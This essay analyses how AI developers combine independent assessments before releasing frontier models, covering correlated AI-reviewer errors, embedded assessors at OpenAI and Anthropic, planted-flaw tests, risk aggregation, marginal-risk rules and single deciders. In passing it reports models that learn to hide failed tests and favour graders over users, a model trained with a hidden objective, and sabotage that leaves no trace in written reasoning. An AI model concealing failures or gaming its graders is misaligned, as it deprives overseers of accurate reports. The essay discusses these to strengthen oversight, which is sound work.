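Evaluators increasingly depend on AI models because people can't read everything a large group of agents produces. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days inside OpenAI and had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

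Poor judgement is harder to allow for when different AI reviewers make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that they often do. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

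In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlapped beyond what their accuracy would predict. They found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. This extends earlier work on self-preference by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 rated their own writing above other texts that people considered equally good.

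Both 2025 papers tested models that are now well behind the frontier, mostly on questions with known answers, so their numbers may not apply to a review of Astra's behaviour. But both found that the errors of more capable models were more alike, so newer reviewers may be even less independent. A developer that replaces its own AI reviewer with a rival's might gain less independence than it expects. An automatic alarm that goes off whenever a model connects to an outside address could add more independence, because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

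Assessments are also less independent if the same grader is used in training and in the pre-launch review. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the company's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. If the grader doesn't penalise a model for hiding failed tests, training can reinforce that behaviour, and a reviewer who relies on the same grader will miss it. The review needs a different grader, preferably one that the training staff have never used.

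### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside the developer for weeks or months and can examine a model while it is still in training. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose well before the model was finished, so tests on the finished model could not have caught it. It also pointed out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example whether its monitors cover every use.

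In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November provide less.

| Assessor | Time and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months; training data, code and intermediate versions of models | OpenAI must agree the models, periods and questions, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to |
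| METR | Samples from the largest reinforcement learning run, with its monitoring records | Covers one run; the scope of a second study, on monitors, is not settled |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, with their raw chains of thought | OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Specialists who study the inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

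Transluce has the clearest payment terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, devices and workspace. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

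The terms on information are more restrictive. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo also needs an attestation, a formal confirmation from OpenAI, before it can publish what employees tell it, unless it finds independent proof. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can report this if OpenAI confirms it or if Apollo finds a matching gap in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects the public from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over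 whether the facts most likely to embarrass it are published.

Critics focused on these limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of what they investigate.

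Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. They had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi expects the dismissals to make other employees more reluctant to talk.

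OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI has good reasons to restrict some material, since a leak could expose its weights or working attacks. The assessors kept a useful right to explain their limits publicly. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

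The four assessors are studying mostly different questions, so they do not provide four checks on the same danger. Apollo and METR are both examining whether monitors can catch misbehaviour, but Transluce is studying the quality of OpenAI's tests and Goodfire is studying the inside of its models. METR could find a gap that Transluce overlooks, because METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, but its first study covers only one training run. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. All four also depend on OpenAI for access, so an omission in its records could mislead several of them at once.

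Who receives the findings may matter more to a release decision than what the public can read. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a launch, will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to the committee. But the six-week study won't finish before mid-January 2027, so it can't inform earlier launches. A longer follow-up, planned for early 2027, would examine how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

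### METR's review inside Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work several times and has disagreed with the company. METR (2026) concluded in May that one part of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised its sample size, questions and framing. METR's own research had already shown that people judge such matters poorly in surveys. Anthropic's report had not taken this into account, which is a good reason to use a reviewer with different methods.

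METR then spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It examined internal data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

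Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR explained in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

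His reason is plausible, but it means readers have to trust METR's interpretation. They can't tell whether 1.1 or 2.9 is nearer the truth, and NDTV reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points. Anthropic could remedy this without publishing everything, by giving a second organisation the same private data to analyse before it sees METR's answer. That would test METR's method, though both organisations would still depend on Anthropic's data.

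In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a question that bears directly on safeguards. A decision-maker who recorded only that METR agreed the risk was low would omit the disagreement that could change what happens next.

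Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, under a separate programme. Anthropic's chief executive has since called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations those agencies license, according to WPXI. Licensing could reduce a developer's power to choose who examines it.

### Planting known flaws

A developer can measure how often evaluation teams miss the same flaws by planting some in the evidence and recording which ones each team finds. For example, someone outside two evaluation teams could plant 50 flaws. Some might be records of a model concealing a failed task, others test runs with a classifier switched off, and others summaries that omit an important caveat. The two teams would then review the evidence separately, without knowing where the flaws are.

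If each evaluator misses 10 of the 50, they would share 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 misses on average by chance. If they share 7, they have a common blind spot, because 7 or more would occur by chance only about once in 8,400 tests. The correlation between their errors is then about 0.6. Four shared misses would be ambiguous, since 4 or more would occur by chance about 10% of the time, and 5 or more about 2% of the time.

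The staff running the test should then look at what the seven flaws have in common. If all of them involved sabotage that left no trace in the model's written reasoning, both evaluators probably relied too much on that reasoning. The evaluators could swap tools and review a new set of flaws. If whichever evaluator uses a particular tool misses the same kind of flaw, the tool is the likely cause. If both keep missing the same kind of flaw whatever tools they use, those flaws may just be hard to find, as the geometry was hard for the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

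Most of the material should be sound, and the staff should count false alarms, because an evaluator could catch every flaw by flagging everything. The flaws must also be hard enough that evaluators miss more than a few. If each evaluator misses only 2 of the 50, chance produces at least one shared miss about 8% of the time, so a single shared miss is weak evidence that the assessments are not independent. Staff must remove every planted flaw before the evidence reaches the decision-maker. The results apply only to the kinds of flaws that staff thought to plant, even if the score is perfect.

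Developers already run exercises that come close to this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. One planted objective can't measure the correlation between teams, but the result shows how much restricted access can limit an evaluator. METR has also attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to look for weaknesses (METR, *Featured Research*). Testing a second organisation with the same planted attacks would show which ones both organisations miss.

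### What shared tools are good for

Shared tools still have two important uses, comparison and replication. If Astra and a rival's model attempt the same tasks in the same environment, a difference between their scores is more likely to reflect a difference between the models. A developer needs such comparisons to estimate marginal risk and to see whether a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways of designing tests that could inform common standards. Some shared tests are also protected against training on the questions. MINT Research reports that MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate benchmark, keeps a reserve of prompts so that it can replace those in use.

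In a replication, a second evaluator repeats the first one's test with the same tools. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, someone may have tested the wrong version of the model, miscounted the runs or changed a setting. If the scores match, those mistakes are less likely, but a fault in the test environment could have affected both scores. The release file should therefore record matching results from shared tools as one replicated finding. A result from a separately built test can count as a second finding.

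## Combining the assessments: minimum standards, weights and trade-offs

The same scores can lead to different release decisions, depending on how a company combines them. Suppose four teams each score a planned release from 0 to 10, where higher is better, and give it 8 for security, 3 for misuse, 9 for commercial value and 8 for law. If the company requires an average of at least 6, the model passes with a 7. If it requires at least 5 in every assessment, the misuse score blocks the release.

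### Averages and minimum standards

When a company averages scores, a strength in one assessment can make up for a weakness in another. In this example, there is no limit to how large a weakness it can make up for. If the misuse score fell to 0, the average would still be 6.25 and the model would still pass.

Giving misuse more weight helps only if the increase is large. If the other three assessments share the remaining weight equally, misuse has to count for about 44% of the total before a misuse score of 3 pulls the combined score below 6.

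Scoring also doesn't give the four assessments a common unit, so the average depends on how generously each team marks. Suppose the finance staff decide they have been too generous and change their 9 to a 4. The average drops to 5.75 and the model fails, although nothing about it has changed.

With minimum standards, no amount of revenue can make up for a poor misuse score. Minimum standards can also separate two options with the same average score. If the company withheld the most dangerous functions from most users, the misuse score might rise to 7 and the commercial score fall to 5. The average would still be 7, but this version would meet every minimum.

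Minimum standards can reject a model over a difference that tests are rarely precise enough to detect. If the minimum is 5 on each of four assessments, a model that scores 4.9 for misuse and 10 on the other three fails, while a model that scores 5 on all four passes. Adding standards also makes false rejections more common. If each assessment has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a sound model, and the errors are independent, the model has a 34% chance of failing at least one of the four.

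Staff also come under pressure when a result is close to a threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that this pressure was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

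### Weighing delay against harm

Weighing is easier to defend when both sides of the comparison are in the same unit. Suppose a company can launch a model now or spend six weeks improving its safeguards. Waiting costs $150 million a week, or $900 million in all. The misuse team believes that launching now carries a 1% chance of a cyberattack that does $200 billion of damage, and that six weeks of work would cut the chance to 0.4%. The reduction is worth

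(0.01 − 0.004) × $200 billion = $1.2 billion

so waiting is worth $300 million more than it costs.

The answer changes if the company counts only its own losses. If it would pay for a tenth of the damage, the safer launch saves it $120 million in expected losses, but launching at once still leaves it $780 million better off than waiting. Waiting would be in its own financial interest only if it bore at least 75% of the harm.

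Few companies would bear all the losses from misuse of their models. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, and the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Two analysts' estimates of the "expected cost of misuse" could therefore differ by a factor of ten if one counts only the company's losses and the other counts everyone's. The decision-maker needs to ask whose losses each estimate includes.

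The $900 million in lost revenue also measures the company's loss, not the public's. If customers buy from a rival while they wait, the company loses revenue but the customers lose little. If no rival has an equally good model, customers may lose more than the company does, because people usually pay less for a product than it is worth to them. A calculation of the public's loss would count the benefits users go without instead of the lost revenue.

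### How far to trust a small probability

At a cost of $900 million, waiting pays only if it cuts the chance of harm by at least 0.45 percentage points. Fairly small changes in the estimates can reverse the decision:

| Chance of harm if launched now | Chance after six weeks | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | $1.2 billion | Wait |
| 1% | 0.6% | $800 million | Launch |
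| 0.5% | 0.2% | $600 million | Launch |
| 3% | 1.2% | $3.6 billion | Wait |

Experience will not show which row is right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% per launch and another puts it at 0.4%. After 100 launches without a catastrophe, the record would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.8 ((0.996 ÷ 0.99)¹⁰⁰). About 500 such launches would be needed to favour it by a factor of 20, and by then the early models would be a poor guide to the latest ones.

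A small estimate is also only as good as the analysis that produced it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider as their example. They split the probability of a disaster into two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

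Suppose the misuse team's analysis has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the chance of harm would be 10% if it were. The chance of harm after six weeks is then 0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 10%, or 0.88%. More than half of that comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

The same possibility raises the chance of harm from launching now to 1.45%, so waiting still cuts the risk by 0.57 percentage points, almost as much as before. A doubtful analysis can be more reliable about the difference in risk between two options than about the risk of either one, as long as the flaw would affect both equally. Staff could also use the six weeks to check the analysis. If they found and fixed half of the possible flaws, the chance of harm after waiting would fall to 0.64%, and the delay would be worth $1.62 billion.

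The decision-maker can avoid relying on a single estimate by asking the misuse team whether six weeks of work would cut the risk by more than 0.45 points. The team should write down its own estimate before it learns what the delay would cost, because someone who knows which estimate would allow a launch may find reasons to believe it.

### Risks accepted one at a time

A company can accept several risks that it would have refused as a whole. Suppose one team accepts a 2% chance that thieves steal the weights and cause a catastrophe, another accepts a 2% chance of catastrophic misuse, and a third accepts a 2% chance that the model causes one on its own. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

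1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

When three catastrophes each have a 2% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 2% if they can only happen together and 6% if no two can happen together. The expected loss doesn't depend on how closely the events are linked. If each catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage, the three risks have a combined expected cost of $12 billion.

Repeated launches have the same effect. A company that accepts a fresh 2% risk of catastrophe with each of ten models has an 18% chance of at least one.

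A company can limit the total risk by setting it first and then dividing it among the teams. If three independent risks shared a 2% total equally, each would have to stay below about 0.67%. The teams would then have to negotiate, because a security team that needed 1% would leave less for the others.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, February 2026) requires each Risk Report to assess every threat separately and to give an overall assessment. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models, which should expose risks that build up over several launches. The policy sets no numerical limit on overall risk. OpenAI's framework directs its advisory group to judge the risk associated with each capability threshold, but it describes no step for adding a model's biological risk to its cyber risk. European rules may fill that gap, since METR's draft based on the EU code has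 the developer judge overall risk as well as each individual risk.

### Majorities that contradict one another

A company may have several reviewers vote instead of scoring. Suppose three reviewers each decide whether the security safeguards are adequate and whether the misuse safeguards are. All three agree that the company should release the model only if both are adequate.

| | Security safeguards adequate? | Misuse safeguards adequate? | Release? |
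|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of reviewers accepts the security safeguards and a majority accepts the misuse safeguards, so under the agreed test the company should launch. But a majority also votes against launching, which makes the group's judgments inconsistent even though each reviewer's own judgments are consistent.

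The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already described a version of it in courts. A majority of judges may find that a contract existed, a different majority may find that the defendant broke it, and most of the judges may still rule for the defendant.

List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that changing how votes are counted cannot fully solve the problem. If a procedure works for any consistent set of individual opinions, gives every reviewer an equal say, and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question, it can give incomplete or inconsistent answers for the group. A company therefore has to give up at least one of these properties or accept that the group's answers will sometimes be incomplete or inconsistent.

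Reviewers can vote on each safeguard and let the results determine whether to release the model, or they can vote only on the release. To compare these methods, suppose each reviewer is right about each safeguard 80% of the time and all errors are independent.

| Chance that the group approves | Votes on each safeguard | Vote on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards are adequate | 80% | 70% |
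| One safeguard is inadequate | 9.3% | 6.9% |

Voting on the release blocks more bad launches but also more good ones, so it suits a company that fears a harmful release much more than a needless delay. The company has to choose the procedure before anyone votes, because in the example with reviewers A, B and C, a chair who chose afterwards could get either result.

The group should record its votes on the safeguards even if only the vote on release decides the outcome. Otherwise the engineers would know that two reviewers objected, but not that one wanted better security and the other better protection against misuse.

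A company can also let security specialists settle the security question and misuse specialists settle the misuse question, instead of giving all reviewers an equal say. Minimum standards usually work this way. The release decision then follows from a single answer to each question, but two other reviewers no longer have the chance to catch one team's mistake.

### Marginal risk as a rule

All of these rules measure the whole risk of the release, whereas a marginal-risk rule counts only what the release adds.

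As an exception, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements for a risk category if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a High or Critical system in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

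Rivals can also affect an ordinary OpenAI release, because the advisory group considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges safeguards. It also considers the model's capability, the associated threats and how well the safeguards work.

Anthropic has come to rely more on marginal risk. Williams and Freund trace this to a clause in the company's original policy that applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where another developer was passing or about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 makes competitors' behaviour part of the basic design. Anthropic now starts from a lower level of safeguards and promises stronger ones if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

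Version 3.0 also sets conditions on arguments based on marginal risk. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

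Marginal reasoning also changes who has to agree. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, though Anthropic's summary of version 3 omits this. When marginal risk plays a major role, the board must also approve the Risk Report, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose consent ordinary decisions don't require.

**The case for the rule.** Suppose models already on the market create a 2% chance of a catastrophe, and a new release would raise it to 2.1%. Withholding the model would prevent only about a twentieth of the total risk but deny users all of its benefits. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy.

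Williams and Freund accept that this collective problem is real. They were at first rather negative about version 3.0, because dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see the policy more favourably after studying it more closely, particularly because the Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps make the company more transparent. The lost promise worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think it is better for the company to admit a constraint than to retain a promise it would not follow.

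Small increases in risk can accumulate even if every developer follows the same release rule. Suppose the rule allows any release that increases the existing risk by no more than a tenth. If the risk starts at 1%, ten such releases can raise it to 2.6%, and 25 can raise it to 10.8%, although each developer can truthfully say that its own release added little. The Frontier Model Forum warns about this "risk creep".

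The rule can also be circular. Two developers might each be willing to hold back a dangerous model if the other did. But if each is certain the other will launch, both will conclude that their own launch adds little risk, and both will go ahead. Anthropic defines marginal analysis in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", so a reviewer can ask for evidence that the competitor would launch regardless.

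Such evidence is hard to get, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to be easily convinced. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if Anthropic had kept the old policy's promise to pause along with its exception for competitors, it would have had an incentive to call a marginal increase small even when it wasn't.

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay ahead of the other developer's gives partial protection. If two developers both followed it, neither could lower its safeguards below the other's. But both could lower them until they were only slightly better than those of a careless third company.

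A fixed baseline does more to prevent small increases in risk from accumulating. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that date doesn't move, more recent releases can't make a new model look harmless by comparison. The advisory group, by contrast, considers what other companies have already released when it reviews safeguards. A developer could report the increase over both baselines, which would show when small increases had added up to a large one.

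A limit on the total would go further still. In the example where each release adds a tenth, a ceiling of 3% would stop the twelfth release. Its developer could fairly complain that others had used up the allowance, and couldn't stop them from ignoring the ceiling. Such a limit therefore needs an agreement between developers or a regulator. Until one exists, a company can apply the limit only to its own models.

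### When a safeguard changes the other assessments

A single safeguard can change several of the four assessments, as Anthropic's experience with customer data shows, but a weighted score treats them as independent.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and responses from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to help detect new kinds of cyberattack. Fable is the more widely available line. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but adds safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

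The records help detect attackers, who can split an operation into requests that each look harmless. Many business customers had zero data retention, under which software analyses each request and then discards it, so no one can compare it with earlier ones. Stolen accounts are also hard to spot without records of normal use, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains.

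Keeping the same records worsens the security, legal and economic assessments. The records could be stolen, and a bank or hospital may have promised its clients not to share their data. The commercial cost was clear from the start. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes Anthropic's admission that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and it offers eligible customers zero retention on its most advanced models.

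Anthropic discusses Fable's data retention in its prospectus, and thezvi lists it as one reason the company grew more slowly in the third quarter. He also blames unpopular models and strong competition from Astra, so it is unclear how much revenue this safeguard cost.

On 1 September, after working with more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a different design. It began releasing an early version on 23 November, and enterprise customers can now keep the records on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). The customer holds the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, occasionally scans the records for 15 minutes at a time and alerts both companies if it finds signs of an attack. Only the customer can see the data behind the alert.

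| Arrangement | Effect on misuse detection | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps records for 30 days | Anthropic can look for patterns and investigate them | They give up control of their data |
| No one keeps records | Software can check requests only as they arrive | They get the most privacy |
| The customer keeps records for 30 days | Software can look for patterns, but only the customer can investigate | They keep control, but have to store records and handle alerts |

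Anthropic kept much of both privacy and detection by redesigning the safeguard, whereas a weighted score would have set how much privacy to give up for better detection. Customers now pay storage fees, which Anthropic expects to be "immaterial", but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that they also have to staff the alert queue.

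The misuse assessment also needed revising. The customer is the right person to alert if a criminal has stolen their account, but if the customer is the attacker, the alert warns them that someone has noticed. Anthropic would know that the software had flagged something but could not read the records to find out what. Before the new system was ready, Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention, so an assessment that relied on 30 days of records would not have applied to them.

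Specialists can deal with such effects by assessing complete arrangements, like the three in the table, rather than scoring a model and then adjusting one safeguard at a time. Otherwise the misuse team may improve its result by asking for records while the lawyers improve theirs by asking for deletion, and the two may never discuss a design that satisfies both.

### Which questions suit which rule

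Minimum standards suit irreversible harms that fall on people who gain little from the release. Theft of the model weights is an example, because a company can't recall the copies. Minimum standards also suit legal prohibitions, but a company should weigh a possible fine or lawsuit over an unclear law along with the other costs.

Weighing the assessments against each other suits choices that a company can later change without much difficulty. If a classifier interrupts too many legitimate users, staff can adjust it the following week. The company can also weigh how long to wait once a model has met its standards, or which customers should get it first. Commercial value needs no minimum. A minimum score of 5 would block a release that earned little but helped hospitals find flaws in their software, even though blocking the release would protect nobody.

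OpenAI's framework relies mainly on minimum standards. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a model rated High is released, and staff also set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard. The advisory group doesn't consider revenue, but OpenAI wants any further measures it recommends to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

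Anthropic combines minimum standards with a weighing of benefits against risks. For models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, it commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its current ones, including classifiers and access controls, regardless of what competitors do. It must also explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The policy sets no rule for how much benefit justifies a given risk, so the result depends heavily on who makes the judgement.

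One objection to minimum standards is that they only hide a trade-off. Someone has to decide that a 0.4% chance of catastrophe is acceptable and 1% is not, presumably by considering what greater safety would cost. A company that applied the standard rigidly would wait six weeks whether the delay cost $900 million or $9 billion. At $9 billion, it would pay $7.50 to avoid each dollar of expected harm.

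That can be wasteful, but the company can set the standard before it knows which model will miss it or how much money is at stake, when its staff have less reason to favour a launch. For the rare case where the standard makes no sense, the company can allow an exception that requires written reasons and the consent of people who did not propose the launch. Anthropic has an exception of this kind, which requires the board and the Trust to approve a decision based largely on marginal risk.

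## Giving the final judgement to one person: reasons for and against

A model can meet every minimum standard while an experienced tester still thinks something is wrong with it. Somebody has to decide how much that doubt should count, because no formula can settle it. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

### What one decider does well

When one person decides, everyone knows who has to explain the result, whereas each member of a committee can point out that the others agreed. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that directors can act on risks more easily if the company has a chief risk officer as a "single point of accountability".

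One person can also apply the same reasoning to every question, which avoids the discursive dilemma that can trap a committee.

The assessments affect one another in ways that specialists may miss. Suppose the misuse team's safeguards depend on 12 engineers reviewing alerts around the clock, while the commercial plan assigns the same 12 to help new customers during launch week. Each assessment looks sound by itself, but someone who reads both can see that the company has counted its engineers twice.

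One person can also decide faster than a committee, which matters most when something goes wrong. If attackers start using a released model in attacks, the harm continues while a committee assembles. Speed is therefore a good reason to let one person stop a release alone, but not to let one person approve it alone, since a launch can nearly always wait a day.

### What can go wrong

A chief executive who owns no shares still faces pressure from investors and employees who gain from growth. According to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, Altman held no equity in the company in November 2023, but nearly 800 employees stood to profit from selling shares at an $86 billion valuation. A safety decision that endangered the sale would have cost many of them money.

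The person making the final judgement also depends on summaries, because nobody who runs a large company can read every test log. A summary can omit an important caveat, as the overview of Astra's system card did.

Specialists may soften their findings if the person making the final decision controls their careers. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a lawsuit by a man who claims that xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot, Grok. This is only an allegation, but a case like this could make other engineers hesitate to object.

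Finally, if one person decides, that person's mistake is the company's mistake. Other arrangements reduce this danger at some cost.

### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who answers for a launch | Who considers the whole release | Speed | Weakness under commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | One person | The decider | Fast | Nobody can stop a decider who wants to launch |
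| Two required signatures | Two people | Both signatories | Fast if they agree | Both may want the launch |
| A veto for each specialist | Everyone who did not object | Possibly nobody | As fast as the slowest specialist | Pressure falls on whoever objects |
| A committee | The group | All members, in discussion | Slow | Members may follow the most senior person |
| A decider whom a board can reverse | The decider, then the board | The decider | Fast to launch, slower to reverse | Directors may see only what the decider shows them |

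A simple calculation shows how these arrangements trade one kind of error for another. Suppose each person judges the whole release, is right 80% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the others. The committee has three members and decides by majority. The board acts as one more judge but reviews only one in four approvals.

| Arrangement | Unsafe releases approved | Safe releases blocked |
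|---|---|---|
| One decider | 20% | 20% |
| Two required signatures | 4% | 36% |
| A veto for each of four specialists | 0.2% | 59% |
| A committee of three | 10% | 10% |
| A decider whom a board can reverse | 16% | 24% |

The board's power to reverse one person's approvals becomes more useful the more often directors review them. If the board reviewed every approval, the results would be the same as requiring two people to sign off.

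The calculation overstates the protection from the specialists' vetoes, because real specialists judge only their own question. If only the misuse team can see a danger, the other three vetoes add no protection, and the chance of missing it returns to 20%. The committee's figures are also too favourable if its members all read the same misleading summary. If everyone made the same mistakes, all five arrangements would approve 20% of unsafe releases.

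A second check can make the first one worse. Schuett and colleagues warn that teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to do it. If two signatories relied on each other and each one's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, both would approve 9% of unsafe releases instead of 4%. A second signatory with the same financial interests might also share the first one's reasons for optimism. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, is one of its founders.

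A committee needs more than a right to give advice. In 2022 Axon, a maker of police equipment, announced without consulting its AI ethics board that it planned to develop drones with Tasers for use in schools. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, which drew attention to the problem but ended their influence.

### The Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to postpone the next morning's launch of Challenger. They feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the boosters. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and the engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

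Thiokol had something close to a veto. According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the NASA engineering manager George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the company's recommendation not to launch, but would not launch against its advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they realised they were not getting through. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers reversed the company's position and recommended launching.

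The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

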